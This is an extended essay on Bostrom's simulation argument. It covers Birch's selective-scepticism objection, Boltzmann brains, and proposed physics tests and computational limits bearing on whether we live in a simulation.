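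If Bostrom instead gives up Good Evidence, he has to fall back on the list of four possibilities. Birch sees three problems with this. Bostrom would have to explain why Ruth should take simulations seriously but not demons or vats. His argument would also no longer start from ordinary trust in science and find a reason for doubt there, which is what made it new. Finally, to get from the four possibilities to a minimum credence in the simulation hypothesis, he would need an extended indifference principle, requiring that if Ruth knows only "if I am not simulated, then a fraction x of people are", her credence that she is simulated should be at least x.

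Birch tests this extension on Bostrom's example of the DNA sequence. Ruth hears that 60% of people carry the sequence, but also that only non-carriers can rely on what they hear. If she has no prior reason to think she is a non-carrier, she has no reason to accept the 60% figure. If she does have such a reason, she has other evidence about whether she carries the sequence, so indifference is unwarranted. Birch concludes that nothing supports the extended principle.

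That leaves Parity of Evidence, and Birch considers several ways it might be false. One is that the limits of computation might be the same whatever a computer is made of, so that Ruth can discover them by studying simulated machines. But Bostrom himself suggests that computers made of nuclear matter or plasma might be faster than ordinary ones. Base reality may contain different materials or have different laws.

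A program cannot do more computing than the machine it runs on, so the real machine must be at least as powerful as any computer it simulates. Birch answers that the simulators need only make Ruth believe in powerful computers, which they could do by simulating one observer's experiences. On Bostrom's account of rendering, the simulators may have to simulate working computers down to their logic elements, since people can check the results. If so, the computers in Ruth's world do set a lower bound on the real machine's power, but this helps Bostrom only a little, because even the fastest of them would need many millions of years to run one human history. His argument depends on planet-sized computers that nobody in her world has built, and to make those seem possible the simulators need only supply the physics from which Bradbury made his estimate.

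The last way starts from Elga's cases of exact duplicates. If Ruth and a brain in a vat have exactly the same experiences and evidence, she may be unsure which of them she is and still keep her beliefs about the world they both inhabit. Suppose the only difference is that the brain sees bananas in the wrong colour. Ruth's uncertainty then threatens only her belief about the colour of bananas. By the same reasoning, Bostrom could let simulated people have quite different lives from Ruth's, as long as their evidence about the limits of computation was as accurate as that of unsimulated people. Birch sees no reason to expect this, since posthuman civilisations might mislead the people they simulate about the laws of physics.

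Birch's treatment of ancestor simulations is too hasty. They are meant to reproduce the mental history of people like the simulators' forebears, who studied base reality and formed certain beliefs about computers. Physicists in a faithful reproduction must come to the same beliefs. Carlsmith points out that they would not be right by luck, because the simulators would have put different evidence into the simulation if base reality had been different. Birch's objection is stronger against simulations made for other purposes, such as games with invented physics, and Ruth cannot tell from inside which kind is more common.

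### A proof on LessWrong

In a discussion with Birch on the online forum LessWrong, *[Paper] On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, a commenter called Benja proved that the extended indifference principle follows from the original one. Birch had been willing to accept the original principle for a person with no other information.

The proof begins with the statement "if I am not simulated, then a fraction x of people are". This is true in exactly two situations that cannot occur together:

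- A: a fraction x of people are simulated.
- B: the fraction is something other than x, and I am simulated.

Let p be the probability of A, given that one of the two holds. By the original principle, the probability that I am simulated is x if A holds. If B holds, it is 1. Averaging the two gives

P(SIM | A or B) = xp + (1 − p) ≥ x

The mathematics is correct. The result is at least x because B can only raise the average. If x is 60% and p is one half, for example, the probability is 0.3 + 0.5 = 80%.

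Birch conceded that he had stated his principle badly, but denied that "A or B" is all Ruth knows. She also has a body of evidence, which is accurate in situation A. Someone with accurate evidence about base reality is much more likely to live there. So even if the fraction is x, Ruth may have reason to put her credence below x.

Adding numbers to Birch's DNA example shows the effect. Suppose 60 people in 100 carry the sequence. A clinic tells every non-carrier the true percentage and gives each carrier a random whole number from 1 to 100. Everybody knows the procedure. All 40 non-carriers hear "60", as do 0.6 carriers on average. Somebody who hears "60", and then learns that it is the true percentage, should be less than 2% confident that she is a carrier. But carriers in a population with another percentage might also hear "60". If every percentage from 1 to 100 was equally likely beforehand,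 then on hearing "60" alone, Ruth's credence that she is a carrier should be about 56%, slightly under the 60% that the extended principle requires.

The example also supports Benja's rejoinder that Birch is really attacking the original principle. Ruth's credences should take account of everything she knows. If what she has heard makes it less likely that she is a carrier, then even if she accepts that 60% of people are carriers, she should not be 60% confident of being one. Birch cannot keep Bostrom's principle for Ruth and reject only the extension, but he can say that the principle does not apply to her because evidence like hers is more common among unsimulated people. Whether it is more common depends on how simulators behave, which the proof cannot establish.

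Benja suggests counting only simulated people to whom physics looks much as it does in base reality. The indifference principle is then hard to dispute, but Bostrom's second option becomes the claim that almost no posthuman civilisation runs many simulations whose inhabitants see evidence like ours. This is easier to believe than the original claim, though perhaps not by much. If there are a million simulated people for every unsimulated one, and one in a thousand of them has accurate evidence about computers, those with accurate evidence still outnumber unsimulated people by a thousand to one, but if only one in a billion has it, unsimulated people outnumber them by the same margin.

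Another commenter in the thread showed how Ruth can use her evidence without first deciding whether to trust it. Let y be her credence, supposing that she is unsimulated, that at least a fraction x of the people with evidence like hers are simulated. By the indifference principle, she can give at most 1 − x to being unsimulated in such a world. But that possibility makes up a share y of all the credence she gives to being unsimulated. So

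Cr(SIM) ≥ 1 − (1 − x)/y

If x is 99.9% and y is only 10%, Ruth's credence that she is simulated must be at least 99%. This is closely related to Thomas's inequality. Thomas's argument also estimates the ratio only on the supposition that Ruth is unsimulated, which is why he presents it as a way around Birch's objection.

A conditional estimate like this does not undermine itself. Ruth may believe that if her map shows the island she is on, there is a well to the north. She can still believe this after deciding that the map probably shows another island. Similarly, she can believe that if she is unsimulated, her descendants may well run enormous numbers of simulations, and her reason for believing this still holds after she concludes that she is simulated.

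Birch's dilemma therefore defeats a simple argument, in which Ruth learns from physics that most people are simulated and then infers that she is, but it does not defeat the conditional version. That version still requires her to treat her bookshelf and her hands as irrelevant to whether she is simulated, and Carlsmith's objection that she might revise the estimate instead of accepting the conclusion still applies.

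### Brains formed by chance

This kind of conditional reasoning works only if Ruth can reason and remembers the physics she has read. A stranger hypothesis casts doubt on both. The molecules of a gas move at random, so there is a tiny chance that they will gather in one corner of their box. There is a far smaller chance that particles drifting through empty space will come together as a working human brain, with memories of a life that never happened. The brain would have a moment's experience and then fall apart. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested in the 1890s that our part of the universe might be a chance fluctuation in a whole that is otherwise in thermal equilibrium.

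Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, estimates the odds against a brain forming in this way at a number with about 10^66 digits. In a universe as old as ours, it has almost certainly never happened. But some cosmological theories predict a universe that keeps fluctuating forever, or at least for an inconceivably longer time. In such a universe, nearly all observers would have formed by random fluctuation, and nearly everyone with Ruth's present experiences would be a brain with no kitchen around it.

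She might try to test this by looking around again. If her surroundings were a fluctuation, they ought to dissolve, so a cup that is still there a second later seems to be good evidence that they aren't one. Carroll replies that her only evidence of having waited is her memory of it, and the same universe would contain many more fluctuations with a false memory of waiting than people who had really waited. This objection applies to any check she remembers making.

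Carroll does not conclude that Ruth should think she is a Boltzmann brain, because she would have got that idea from cosmology, and a Boltzmann brain's knowledge of cosmology fluctuated into its head along with everything else. He borrows the term "cognitively unstable" from the philosopher David Albert for theories like this, which "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed". Carroll grants that such a theory might be true, and that no evidence could noticeably lower its probability, since the evidence might also be a fluctuation. He therefore proposes giving cosmologies dominated by random observers a prior probability of zero or nearly zero.

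This is a drastic remedy. Instability is a fact about what Ruth can justifiably believe, and the universe might be one in which she cannot justifiably believe the truth about it. Wallace (2022), in *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics*, argues more modestly that the apparent evidence for theories of this kind does not support them. Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, argue that the mistake is to use only part of the evidence. We infer the laws of physics by trusting our records of the past, so we cannot then drop that trust and use the laws to show that the records are false. Both diagnoses explain why the cosmologist has no good argument that she is a Boltzmann brain, without requiring her to declare a theory false because it is inconvenient.

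Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, also thinks a separate principle about instability is unnecessary, because ordinary Bayesian reasoning already gives these theories a very low probability. But it is hard to decide how probable Ruth's observations are on each theory. If she treats herself as a random pick from all observers, her orderly experience would be extremely surprising in a universe full of random brains. Carroll warns against that assumption with an example from the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki. Suppose there is an even chance that a trillion intelligent creatures live in Jupiter's atmosphere. Someone who treats herself as a random pick from all the intelligent beings in the solar system would conclude, from being human, that the chance is below 1%, without ever observing Jupiter.

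Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, observes that being confident one is not a Boltzmann brain also seems unstable. If Ruth trusts her cosmological evidence, and it favours a universe with a great many random duplicates of her, then she has reason to wonder again whether she is one of them. So she cannot choose between the two views on the basis of instability alone.

### Whether the parallel holds

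In *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument*, Lyle Crawford (2013) challenges Bostrom with an argument of the same structure, which concludes that Crawford is a "freak observer", or Boltzmann brain, formed by a quantum or thermal fluctuation. This conflicts with Bostrom's conclusion, because a freak observer is not simulated. Freak observers would outnumber simulated people in any cosmology that predicts them. A civilisation that ran a trillion ancestor simulations would create about 10^23 simulated people, a number with 24 digits. In the long-lived universe that Carroll considers, the number of Boltzmann brains has something like 10^122 digits.

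Anyone who thinks that the number of observers of each kind settles which kind we are should therefore worry first about being a freak observer. Crawford's other objection is that the numbers do not settle this, because evidence that simulated people or freak observers exist is no reason to think that we are among them. This rejects the indifference principle in both cases, and Elga's example of Dr. Evil and his duplicate on Earth makes that hard to accept in general. But anyone who applies the principle to simulations and not to freak observers still has to justify the difference.

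Godfrey-Smith makes the same comparison, arguing that if the Boltzmann brain hypothesis is unstable, so is the simulation hypothesis. Anyone who seriously suspects she is simulated, he argues, must also suspect that her memories are "cooked up" and her background knowledge worthless. Chalmers agrees with Carroll about Boltzmann brains but denies that simulations are like them. He appeals to simulation realism, on which a simulated Ruth who remembers a physics lecture did attend one, and what she learned there about electrons is true of the electrons in her world. Chalmers thinks many everyday beliefs would be safe even in a simulation of only part of the world.

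This reply is strong on memory and reasoning. Ruth remembers the lecture because it took place in the simulation, and if the lecturer had said something else, she would remember something else. A Boltzmann brain has no such connection to the past, so its memories would be the same whatever had happened. This difference depends only on the causal connection, so it holds even if simulated electrons are not real. The two cases would be similar only if the simulation had started this morning or its operators tampered with her thinking.

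Simulation realism does not, however, help establish the limits of computation in base reality. Even if Ruth's beliefs about the computers in her own world are all true, they may be a poor guide to the simulators' computers. Chalmers has answered Godfrey-Smith's charge that she could trust nothing, but answering Birch's narrower charge still requires the conditional estimate.

### Which premise to give up

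Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, a blog post of 2026, draws a different lesson from the Boltzmann case. Schwarz, a philosopher, thinks that arguments of this type go wrong at the indifference principle. He writes Physics for what we take ourselves to know about the physical world, and Boltzmann for the hypothesis that I am a Boltzmann brain. He then reasons as follows:

1. Physics entails that we live on a planet, and a Boltzmann brain does not, so P(Physics | Boltzmann) = 0.
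2. Physics makes it likely that there are many Boltzmann brains with experiences just like mine, so by indifference P(Boltzmann | Physics) is high.
3. Therefore P(Physics) must be low.

We have to give up either indifference or our trust in empirical methods, he concludes, and it should be indifference.

The derivation does not work as it stands. If P(Physics | Boltzmann) is exactly 0, then Physics and Boltzmann have no chance of being true together. So if P(Physics) is above 0, P(Boltzmann | Physics) must be 0, not high. The two premises are consistent only if P(Physics) is 0, and then the usual definition gives P(Boltzmann | Physics) no value. Bostrom's principle would not supply the second premise either. It applies only when Ruth has no information about which of the people in question she is, and she has such information if Physics includes the fact that she lives on a planet.

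A small change repairs the argument. Let Physics contain only claims about the universe in general, such as its age and its laws, and nothing about where Ruth is. P(Physics | Boltzmann) is then small but not zero, because a random brain would be lucky to have hit on the true cosmology. By Bayes's theorem,

P(Physics) = P(Physics | Boltzmann) × P(Boltzmann) / P(Boltzmann | Physics)

Since P(Boltzmann) cannot exceed 1, P(Physics) is at most P(Physics | Boltzmann) divided by P(Boltzmann | Physics). If these are one in a thousand and 90%, Ruth's credence in her physics is at most about one in 900. So, as Schwarz wanted to show, someone who is confident of such a cosmology cannot also be indifferent about which of its observers she is.

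Schwarz gives up indifference because he thinks sceptical scenarios deserve very little credence from the start. There is a possible world exactly like ours until tomorrow, when everything turns into plum jam. Nothing we have observed rules it out, and there are at least as many such worlds as orderly ones, yet nobody should take them seriously. Schwarz thinks the same about a world in which his experiences come from a program. Even if simulated objects are real, the hypothesis adds a hidden layer of reality, and he compares it to supposing that ectoplasm angels, undetectable by any ordinary means, fill the café where he is writing. He admits that this begs the question against someone who thinks we are simulated, but he sees no need to argue from premises a sceptic would accept.

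The position is consistent, but it is demanding when simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated ones. Suppose Ruth accepts that there are a trillion simulated people for every unsimulated one, and wants to stay 99% confident that she is unsimulated. She must then think she is about 10^14 times as likely to be any particular unsimulated person as any particular simulated one. Schwarz can reply that we already treat the plum jam worlds this way. But nobody has evidence that any plum jam world exists, whereas Ruth has accepted that the simulated people do.

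*Against Self-Location* (2024) takes a less committed position. It argues that no physical process assigns a person to either a real life or an identical simulated one, so there is no objective probability for her credence to match. Ruth may then be confident that she is simulated, or equally confident that she isn't, and the simulation argument establishes little by itself. On this view too, the argument fails at the indifference step.

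Schwarz also asks how far simulation realism would protect Bostrom's evidence. He distinguishes positive empirical conclusions, that something exists or has a certain structure, from negative ones, that there are no further things, structures or layers of reality. If Ruth is simulated and her cup is nonetheless real, her methods work well for positive conclusions, such as that there is a cup or that silicon conducts electricity under certain conditions. They fail when she concludes that nothing lies beyond the world she can observe. An argument for the simulation hypothesis that used only positive conclusions would therefore not undermine itself.

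Bostrom's argument relies on negative conclusions as well as positive ones. That physical law allows very fast computers is a positive conclusion, at least about Ruth's own world. But the fraction of people who are simulated also depends on how many are not, and to keep that number small, Ruth must conclude that no huge unsimulated population exists out of sight. If she is simulated, she is badly placed to draw that negative conclusion. The conditional version again does better, because she draws it only on the supposition that her world is base reality.

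Schwarz then describes how a believer could avoid the instability. Suppose our empirical methods include a restricted indifference principle, which covers only simulated and unsimulated people with the same experiences. If the positive evidence then shows that most people with our experiences are simulated, the same methods lead to the conclusion that there is an extra layer of reality. The methods have then not failed about what lies beyond the observable world, since they have correctly revealed a layer there. Schwarz concedes that believing the simulation hypothesis on empirical grounds may not be inherently unstable or incoherent.

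He remains unpersuaded because he gave hidden layers of reality almost no credence to begin with and does not count indifference among his empirical methods. Chalmers starts from a different prior and accepts a restricted form of indifference, so he can take the same facts about computers as a reason to give the hypothesis a credence of 25%.

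## What physics and computation could show

People who call the simulation hypothesis untestable usually mean that a good enough simulation would be indistinguishable from base reality. This could mean that a person's present experience would be the same whether or not they are simulated, or that no possible observation could change how likely it is that they are. The first claim may well be true while the second is false.

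In his FAQ, Bostrom gives the example of simulators making a window pop up in front of someone like Ruth, with a message that she is living in a computer simulation. Suppose they do this once in the lives of one simulated person in a thousand, and that one unsimulated person in a million sees such a window because of a hallucination or a prank. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000. If Ruth's credence that she is simulated was 25%, her odds were 1 to 3. Seeing the window multiplies them by 1,000, which raises her credence to 99.7%.

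Almost no one, simulated or not, ever sees a window. But seeing none is very slightly less common among simulated people, so if Ruth never sees one, her credence that she is simulated should fall from 25% to 24.98%. To leave no evidence at all, simulators would therefore have to make simulated people see each thing as often as unsimulated people do, including the occasional hallucinated window.

Most supposed evidence of this kind is about as likely if we are simulated as if we are not. People already report "glitches in the Matrix", for example, but Bostrom expects such reports even if we are not simulated, because people hallucinate, misremember and lie.

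Evidence for the simulation hypothesis can also be indirect. Suppose Ruth gives a third of her credence to each of Bostrom's three options and treats them as exclusive. Humanity then comes close to technological maturity with no serious danger in sight. Suppose the probability of this was 1% under the first option, that almost no civilisation survives to maturity, and 50% under each of the other two. Her credence in the first option falls to about 1%, and her credence in each of the others rises to about 49.5%. If she accepts the indifference principle, her credence that she is simulated rises from about a third to about a half, even though she has seen nothing out of the ordinary.

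Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis is testable, in that observations could make it more or less probable. He doubts that any simple experiment would settle the question, and thinks it might be unwise to run one that could. Several physicists have nevertheless proposed experiments.

### A grid beneath space

Nuclear physicists already simulate tiny volumes of space. The theory of the strong nuclear force is too hard to solve exactly, so they replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, called a lattice, and calculate the fields at those points. The volumes are a few femtometres across (a proton is a little under two femtometres), and the points are about a tenth of a femtometre apart. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) extrapolated the growth of these calculations to volumes the size of a cell and then of a human being.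 They asked what the inhabitants of such a simulation could notice if its makers had used a cubic grid and the methods that need the least computation.

A cubic grid differs by direction, because its points are closer together along its axes than along its diagonals. A particle with a wavelength much longer than the spacing would behave as if space were continuous, but one with a wavelength close to the spacing would move differently in different directions. Particles with shorter wavelengths have higher energies, so the best place to look for this effect is in cosmic rays, which include the most energetic particles known. Cosmic rays are mostly atomic nuclei from space, and a few carry about 10^11 GeV each, the energy of a tennis ball moving at 85 kilometres per hour.

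The grid would also set a maximum energy, roughly in inverse proportion to its spacing. Even without a grid, physicists expect cosmic rays to become scarce at around 10^11 GeV, because protons above a certain energy lose energy by colliding with the faint microwave radiation that fills space. Observatories do see a decline there. The grid spacing can be no larger than about 10^-12 femtometres, because a coarser grid would stop cosmic rays at lower energies than those observed.

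If the spacing is close to this limit, the grid might be causing the decline. The most energetic rays would then arrive unevenly, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. If the spacing is much finer, collisions with microwaves would stop the rays first and hide the grid's effect. The limit is about 60 million times the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect current theories to break down, so a grid could be far too fine to detect this way.

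Beane and colleagues also considered the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. In 2012 its measured magnetism disagreed slightly with theory. A crude grid could account for the difference, but only if its spacing were almost 3,000 times the cosmic-ray limit. They mention in passing that the cosmological constant, which makes the universe's expansion accelerate, might be zero, with its measured value a rounding error. They concede that nobody can test this at present.

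The test could detect a simulation that calculates the whole universe on one uniform grid, using methods that human physicists have already improved on. Beane and colleagues say that probably only the very earliest simulations would be so crude. Corrections to the method would hide most of the traces they looked for, though not the maximum energy. Bostrom objects that a uniform grid across the observable universe would waste a huge amount of computing power. Beane and colleagues' estimate of how computation grows as the grid gets finer supports him. For a fixed volume, halving the grid spacing takes about 64 times as much computation, so going from a tenth of a femtometre to 10^-12 femtometres would take about 10^66 times as much, even for a volume no larger than an atomic nucleus.

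Failing to find a cubic pattern is therefore almost no evidence against simulations that fill in detail on demand. Finding one would be remarkable, but it would fit digital physics just as well as the simulation hypothesis.

### Quantum experiments and the unread detector

The physicist Tom Campbell proposes looking for signs of rendering on demand with variations on the double-slit experiment. In the standard experiment, physicists fire photons, or particles of light, one at a time at a barrier with two slits and record where each lands on a screen behind it. After many photons, the landing points form bright and dark bands, as though each photon had passed through both slits as a wave. If a detector registers which slit each photon goes through, the points form a smooth spread instead.

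In the double-slit experiment, light forms interference bands on a screen, but the bands disappear when detectors record which slit each photon goes through. Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues (2017), in *On testing the simulation theory*, suggest that this happens because the universe works like a video game. A simulator with limited resources would calculate a result only when the information became available to a player. If so, detecting the photons should not be enough to remove the bands, because the detector is only part of the game. The bands should disappear only if a record of the photons' paths is available to an experimenter when she looks at the screen.

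Their simplest test is to leave the detectors at the slits switched on but unplug the cables to the recording device. Their hypothesis predicts interference bands and standard quantum theory predicts a smooth spread, so the result could distinguish the two. *Bohr's complementarity* (2026), a discussion of the standard theory, explains that there is no interference once the detector carries information about the path, even if nobody reads it. *A Physics Lab Inside Your Head* (2023) makes the same point with a model in which the detector is a single quantum bit, whose interaction with the photon is enough to remove the interference.

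In another version, the experimenters store the path data from each run on one USB drive and the screen data on another, without looking at either. They then destroy a random half of the path drives beyond recovery. Campbell and colleagues would count the test as successful if the screen drives showed bands only for the runs whose path drives had been destroyed. On the standard theory, the screen data were fixed when the photons landed, and no drive would show bands.

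The remaining tests use a quantum eraser. The experimenters create entangled pairs of photons and send one photon of each pair to the screen. Its twin, which carries information about the first photon's path, goes to equipment that randomly either reveals the path or destroys the information. The photons on the screen form a smooth spread when the path is revealed, and bands when the information is destroyed, though the bands appear only after the experimenters sort the photons by which of two detectors the twin hit.

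The screen photon can land before its twin reaches this equipment. Campbell and colleagues calculate that the place where it lands should then help to predict whether the path information will survive:

P(information kept | landing point x) = 1 / (1 + 2cos²(πx/a))

Here a is the distance between neighbouring bright bands. In the middle of a dark band the cosine is zero and the information is certain to survive, and in the middle of a bright band the probability is one third. If this worked, a microprocessor could predict an event that is supposed to be random.

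The photons with erased paths form two sets of bands, one for each detector, but the formula treats them as one set. The bright bands of one set fall on the dark bands of the other. Together they make a smooth spread, so standard theory puts the probability at one half wherever the photon lands. The bands appear only when the experimenters match each photon's landing point with its twin's result, which they cannot do until the twin has arrived.

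The same oversight affects the most ambitious test. Ruth sees where each photon lands and then has up to half a minute to decide whether to keep its twin's path information. Suppose the landing points follow the bands whenever she lets the information go, and the smooth spread whenever she keeps it. Suppose also that she keeps it if the photon has landed in the brighter half of the pattern, and otherwise lets it go. The probability of landing in the brighter half is then 50%, as under the smooth spread, and the probability of landing in the darker half is 18%, as under the bands. These should add up to 100%, but they add up to 68%, which is impossible.

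Standard theory predicts a smooth spread whatever Ruth does, because the unsorted photons never show bands. Campbell and colleagues nevertheless conclude that any possible outcome of the experiment would be new. The pattern might change abruptly, it might show bands although the path is on record, or it might always be smooth, which they would regard as a strong sign that reality is simulated. But a smooth pattern is certain in an unsimulated world, so seeing one cannot raise Ruth's credence that she is simulated.

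These tests could not detect simulated people in any case, because they require observers whose decisions come from outside the program, like those of a brain in a vat. If Ruth's mind were part of the program, the simulator could work out what she would do. This requirement fits Campbell's wider theory, in which consciousness is fundamental and generates the physical world, so no posthuman civilisation is needed.

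Campbell presented the experiments publicly in 2016, and teams have since begun work on them. *New Quantum Experiments to Test Simulation Hypothesis and its Connection to Consciousness* (2024), a press release from CUSAC, the organisation he founded, lists Farbod Khoshnoud's group at Cal Poly Pomona and an unnamed Canadian university. The University of Arizona's *TSC 2026 Speaker* page, written for a conference on consciousness, still gave late 2023 or early 2024 as the date for first results. David Chartrand, CUSAC's executive director, reported privately in 2026 that seven quantum-eraser experiments at Polytechnique Montréal over three years had falsified one version of the hypothesis, according to Psi Encyclopedia's *Thomas Warren Campbell*. The encyclopaedia treats this as provisional because it rests on a personal communication. CUSAC has little motive to invent a failure of its founder's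 prediction, but physicists cannot assess the experiments without a description of them.

### Too hard or too expensive

Other physicists have argued that a simulation of our world is impossible. *Quantized Gravitational Responses, the Sign Problem, and Quantum Complexity*, by Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin, is about the difficulty of simulating certain quantum systems on ordinary computers. In 2017 some news reports described it as proof that we are not living in a simulation.

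Listing the full quantum state of 300 particles that can each be spin up or spin down takes 2^300 numbers, or about 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists avoid making the list by sampling configurations at random, choosing those with larger weights more often. This method, quantum Monte Carlo, works badly when some weights are negative. Large positive and negative contributions then nearly cancel, and the number of samples needed for a reliable answer grows exponentially with the size of the system. Ringel and Kovrizhin showed that a broad class of reformulations cannot remove the negative weights for certain systems, including some related to the quantum Hall effect (in which a thin layer of electrons in a strong magnetic field conducts in exact steps).

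The result applies to one family of methods on one kind of computer. Bostrom replies that the simulators could use quantum computers, which would need only 300 quantum bits to hold the state of those 300 particles. The simulators could also skip the electrons and produce only what the experimenters see. A physicist who measures the conductance of a quantum Hall sample reads a number from a meter, and simulators who know the law could supply that number without simulating the sample.

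The simulators would find it harder to cheat if people inside the simulation built large quantum computers. Ruth could have such a machine factor an enormous number, then multiply the factors to check the answer. The simulators would have to produce the right factors, using a quantum computer, a vast classical one or a method she doesn't know. Getting the right factors would not tell her whether she is simulated.

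In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Franco Vazza uses the physical link between information and energy to estimate the energy and power needed to simulate the visible universe, the Earth alone, and the Earth at a resolution just fine enough to agree with observations of high-energy neutrinos. He concludes that all three would take impossible or literally astronomical amounts of energy or power, and that no universe with the same properties as ours could simulate ours.

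A rough calculation for the Earth shows why the numbers are so large. The Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can contain, is about 10^75 bits for the Earth. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on the temperature. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of deep space, erasing a 10^75-bit description of the Earth from memory just once would take at least the energy released by converting about 140,000 Suns entirely into energy.

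Simulating only people's brains would take far less energy. On the highest estimate, all the brains in human history need about 1.5 × 10^37 operations. If each operation erased a thousand bits at the same temperature, the total energy needed would be less than humanity now uses in six hours. Simulating the surroundings would add to this, but even a million times as much energy would be less than the Sun gives off in a second.

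Bostrom answers that critics who assume a fully comprehensive simulation "miss the point", because he never proposed one. Vazza's low-resolution case seems designed to answer this reply. Very-high-energy neutrinos interact with matter at distances far smaller than an atom, so simulating them directly would require extremely fine detail. But physicists observe only faint flashes in a detector, such as the one buried in the Antarctic ice, and a program could generate a plausible record of these flashes without simulating any neutrino's path through the Earth. It would have to keep the record consistent with known physical laws and with other detectors, which is a far smaller task.

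Vazza allows that a universe with very different physics could simulate ours. But the simulation argument concerns ancestor simulations, whose makers reproduce their own past, so their physics should be like ours and Vazza's limits should apply to them. On his estimates, ancestor simulations must leave out nearly all the detail, as Bostrom assumed from the start. People who think we live in a complete simulation have to suppose that base reality has other laws, and then we can't use what we learn about energy or information here to judge how likely such simulations are.

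### Physics without an algorithm

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, make the strongest claim, that the simulation hypothesis is logically impossible. Their argument starts from a hoped-for theory of quantum gravity, which would explain how space and time arise. They represent the theory as a finite list of axioms with mechanical rules for drawing conclusions, and require it to be consistent and able to express arithmetic.

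Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that in any system of this kind there are true statements that the rules cannot prove. Faizal and colleagues add two related results. Alfred Tarski showed that such a system cannot define truth for its own statements, and Gregory Chaitin showed that it cannot prove that any particular string of digits is more complex than a certain fixed limit. They infer that no algorithm could give a complete account of physics and that nature must also contain something non-algorithmic, which they represent by adding a "truth predicate" that certifies truths the rules cannot prove. "Any simulation is inherently algorithmic", Faizal says in his university's statement, *UBCO study debunks the idea that the universe is a computer simulation* (UBC Okanagan, 2025), and he concludes that the universe cannot be a simulation.

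The argument's weak step is the inference from limits on what a system can prove to limits on what a program can run. In John Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid is on or off, and a simple rule determines its next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. No algorithm can determine, for every possible starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually die out. Yet a laptop can run any finite pattern exactly, for as many steps as its memory allows. Similarly, a simulator has to compute the next state of the world, which doesn't require proving every truth about the world's future.

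Faizal and colleagues point out that undecidable questions also occur in physics, such as whether a material has a spectral gap, a minimum energy needed to raise it from its lowest state. No algorithm can answer this for every model material, but the difficulty comes from treating the material as infinitely large. For any finite sample, a computer can in principle calculate the energies as precisely as anyone could measure them. So the undecidability of the general question is not evidence that nature does anything a computer could not.

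Faizal and colleagues could still be right that physics has a non-algorithmic part, for reasons other than Gödel's theorem. They cite Roger Penrose, who has long argued that mathematicians can see truths that no algorithm could prove, and that their brains do so through a still unknown quantum process. Critics usually reply that a mathematician can see that a system's unprovable statement is true only if she knows that the system is consistent, which she cannot know infallibly. If Penrose is right, an ordinary computer could not reproduce human thought, and simulated people like us would be impossible. Brains in vats would still be possible, because they would keep the quantum process.

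If natural processes can do what algorithms can't, engineers in base reality might build machines that use them, and a simulation running on such a machine would not be purely algorithmic. An incomplete simulation would not need these processes, because everything physicists have ever recorded is a finite list of numbers of limited precision, and a program can reproduce any such list.

### Simulations inside simulations

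In *What Computer Science Has to Say about the Simulation Hypothesis*, the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert assumes the opposite, that a computer could calculate how our universe develops. He also assumes that the universe can contain a computer able to run any program, and asks whether a universe could contain an exact simulation of itself.

Wolpert argues that a computer could simulate the universe that contains it, despite two apparent obstacles. The computer is only part of its universe, so it has fewer possible states than the whole and cannot store a complete description of every state the whole might be in. The simulated universe would also have to contain the same computer running the same simulation, and so on without end. Wolpert applies a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, by which a program can be written that obtains and uses a complete copy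 of its own text. The program does not have to store the endless series of copies. It needs a finite description of how the universe began, including itself, from which it can calculate everything else step by step, using more and more memory.

Such a simulation could not run ahead of the universe it was in. If it finished calculating tomorrow's events before they happened, somebody could read the result and do the opposite. It would also need unlimited time and memory, and the accelerating expansion of our universe probably limits how much of each any one computer can have. So the theorem shows that self-simulation involves no contradiction, but not that it could happen in our universe. Wolpert argues that if it did happen, there would be two identical versions of us, both equally real. Whether he or Faizal has the right starting point depends on whether physics is computable, which neither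 establishes.

Ancestor simulations do not have to be exact, so they raise easier questions. The philosopher Anthony Brueckner objected in 2008 that simulated people could not run simulations of their own. But a simulated laptop does compute, even though it is not a physical machine, just as a simulated pocket calculator does add. Bostrom replied in 2009 that Brueckner had misconstrued his argument. In any case, Bostrom's formula does not require simulations within simulations. The number of simulations is enormous because computers in unsimulated civilisations are so fast, and it would be just as large if no simulated person ever wrote a program.

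Nesting simulations does not increase the number of simulated people if the computer in base reality can do only a limited amount of work. Suppose it performs 10^42 operations per second and is running many human histories when the people in one of them build a planet-sized computer that is just as fast. Simulating this inner computer at full speed would take all of the outer computer's capacity. The simulators could slow that history down without its inhabitants noticing, but every operation on the inner computer would still use at least one operation on the outer one. People simulated on the inner computer would therefore take the place of others whom the simulators could have simulated directly.

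Bostrom expects the simulators to prevent this. They could limit the computing power of simulated civilisations or end a simulation soon after its inhabitants started to use too much, perhaps moving the inhabitants elsewhere. They might have to watch for the problem as it developed, because Rice's theorem, which Wolpert applies to simulations, rules out any general procedure for deciding from a program whether what it computes has a given property.

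One consequence, in Bostrom's view, is that most civilisations are simulated but never run genuine simulations themselves, unless base reality allows infinite computation. The same is true of any branching series of simulations that eventually ends. If each civilisation that runs simulations runs a thousand, and the process ends after three levels, about 99.9% of all civilisations are at the lowest level and run none. We have not yet created simulated people, which is what we should expect if we are at that level, but also if we are an unsimulated civilisation with computers as slow as ours.

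## Whether the hypothesis makes any difference

If no experiment is likely to settle whether we live in a simulation, some people may call the question idle. They could mean that a claim nobody can check has no meaning, that the claim explains nothing, or that it gives us no reason to act differently. These objections are separate. For example, a letter that burned before anyone read it had a meaning, even though it explained nothing to anyone and changed nobody's plans.

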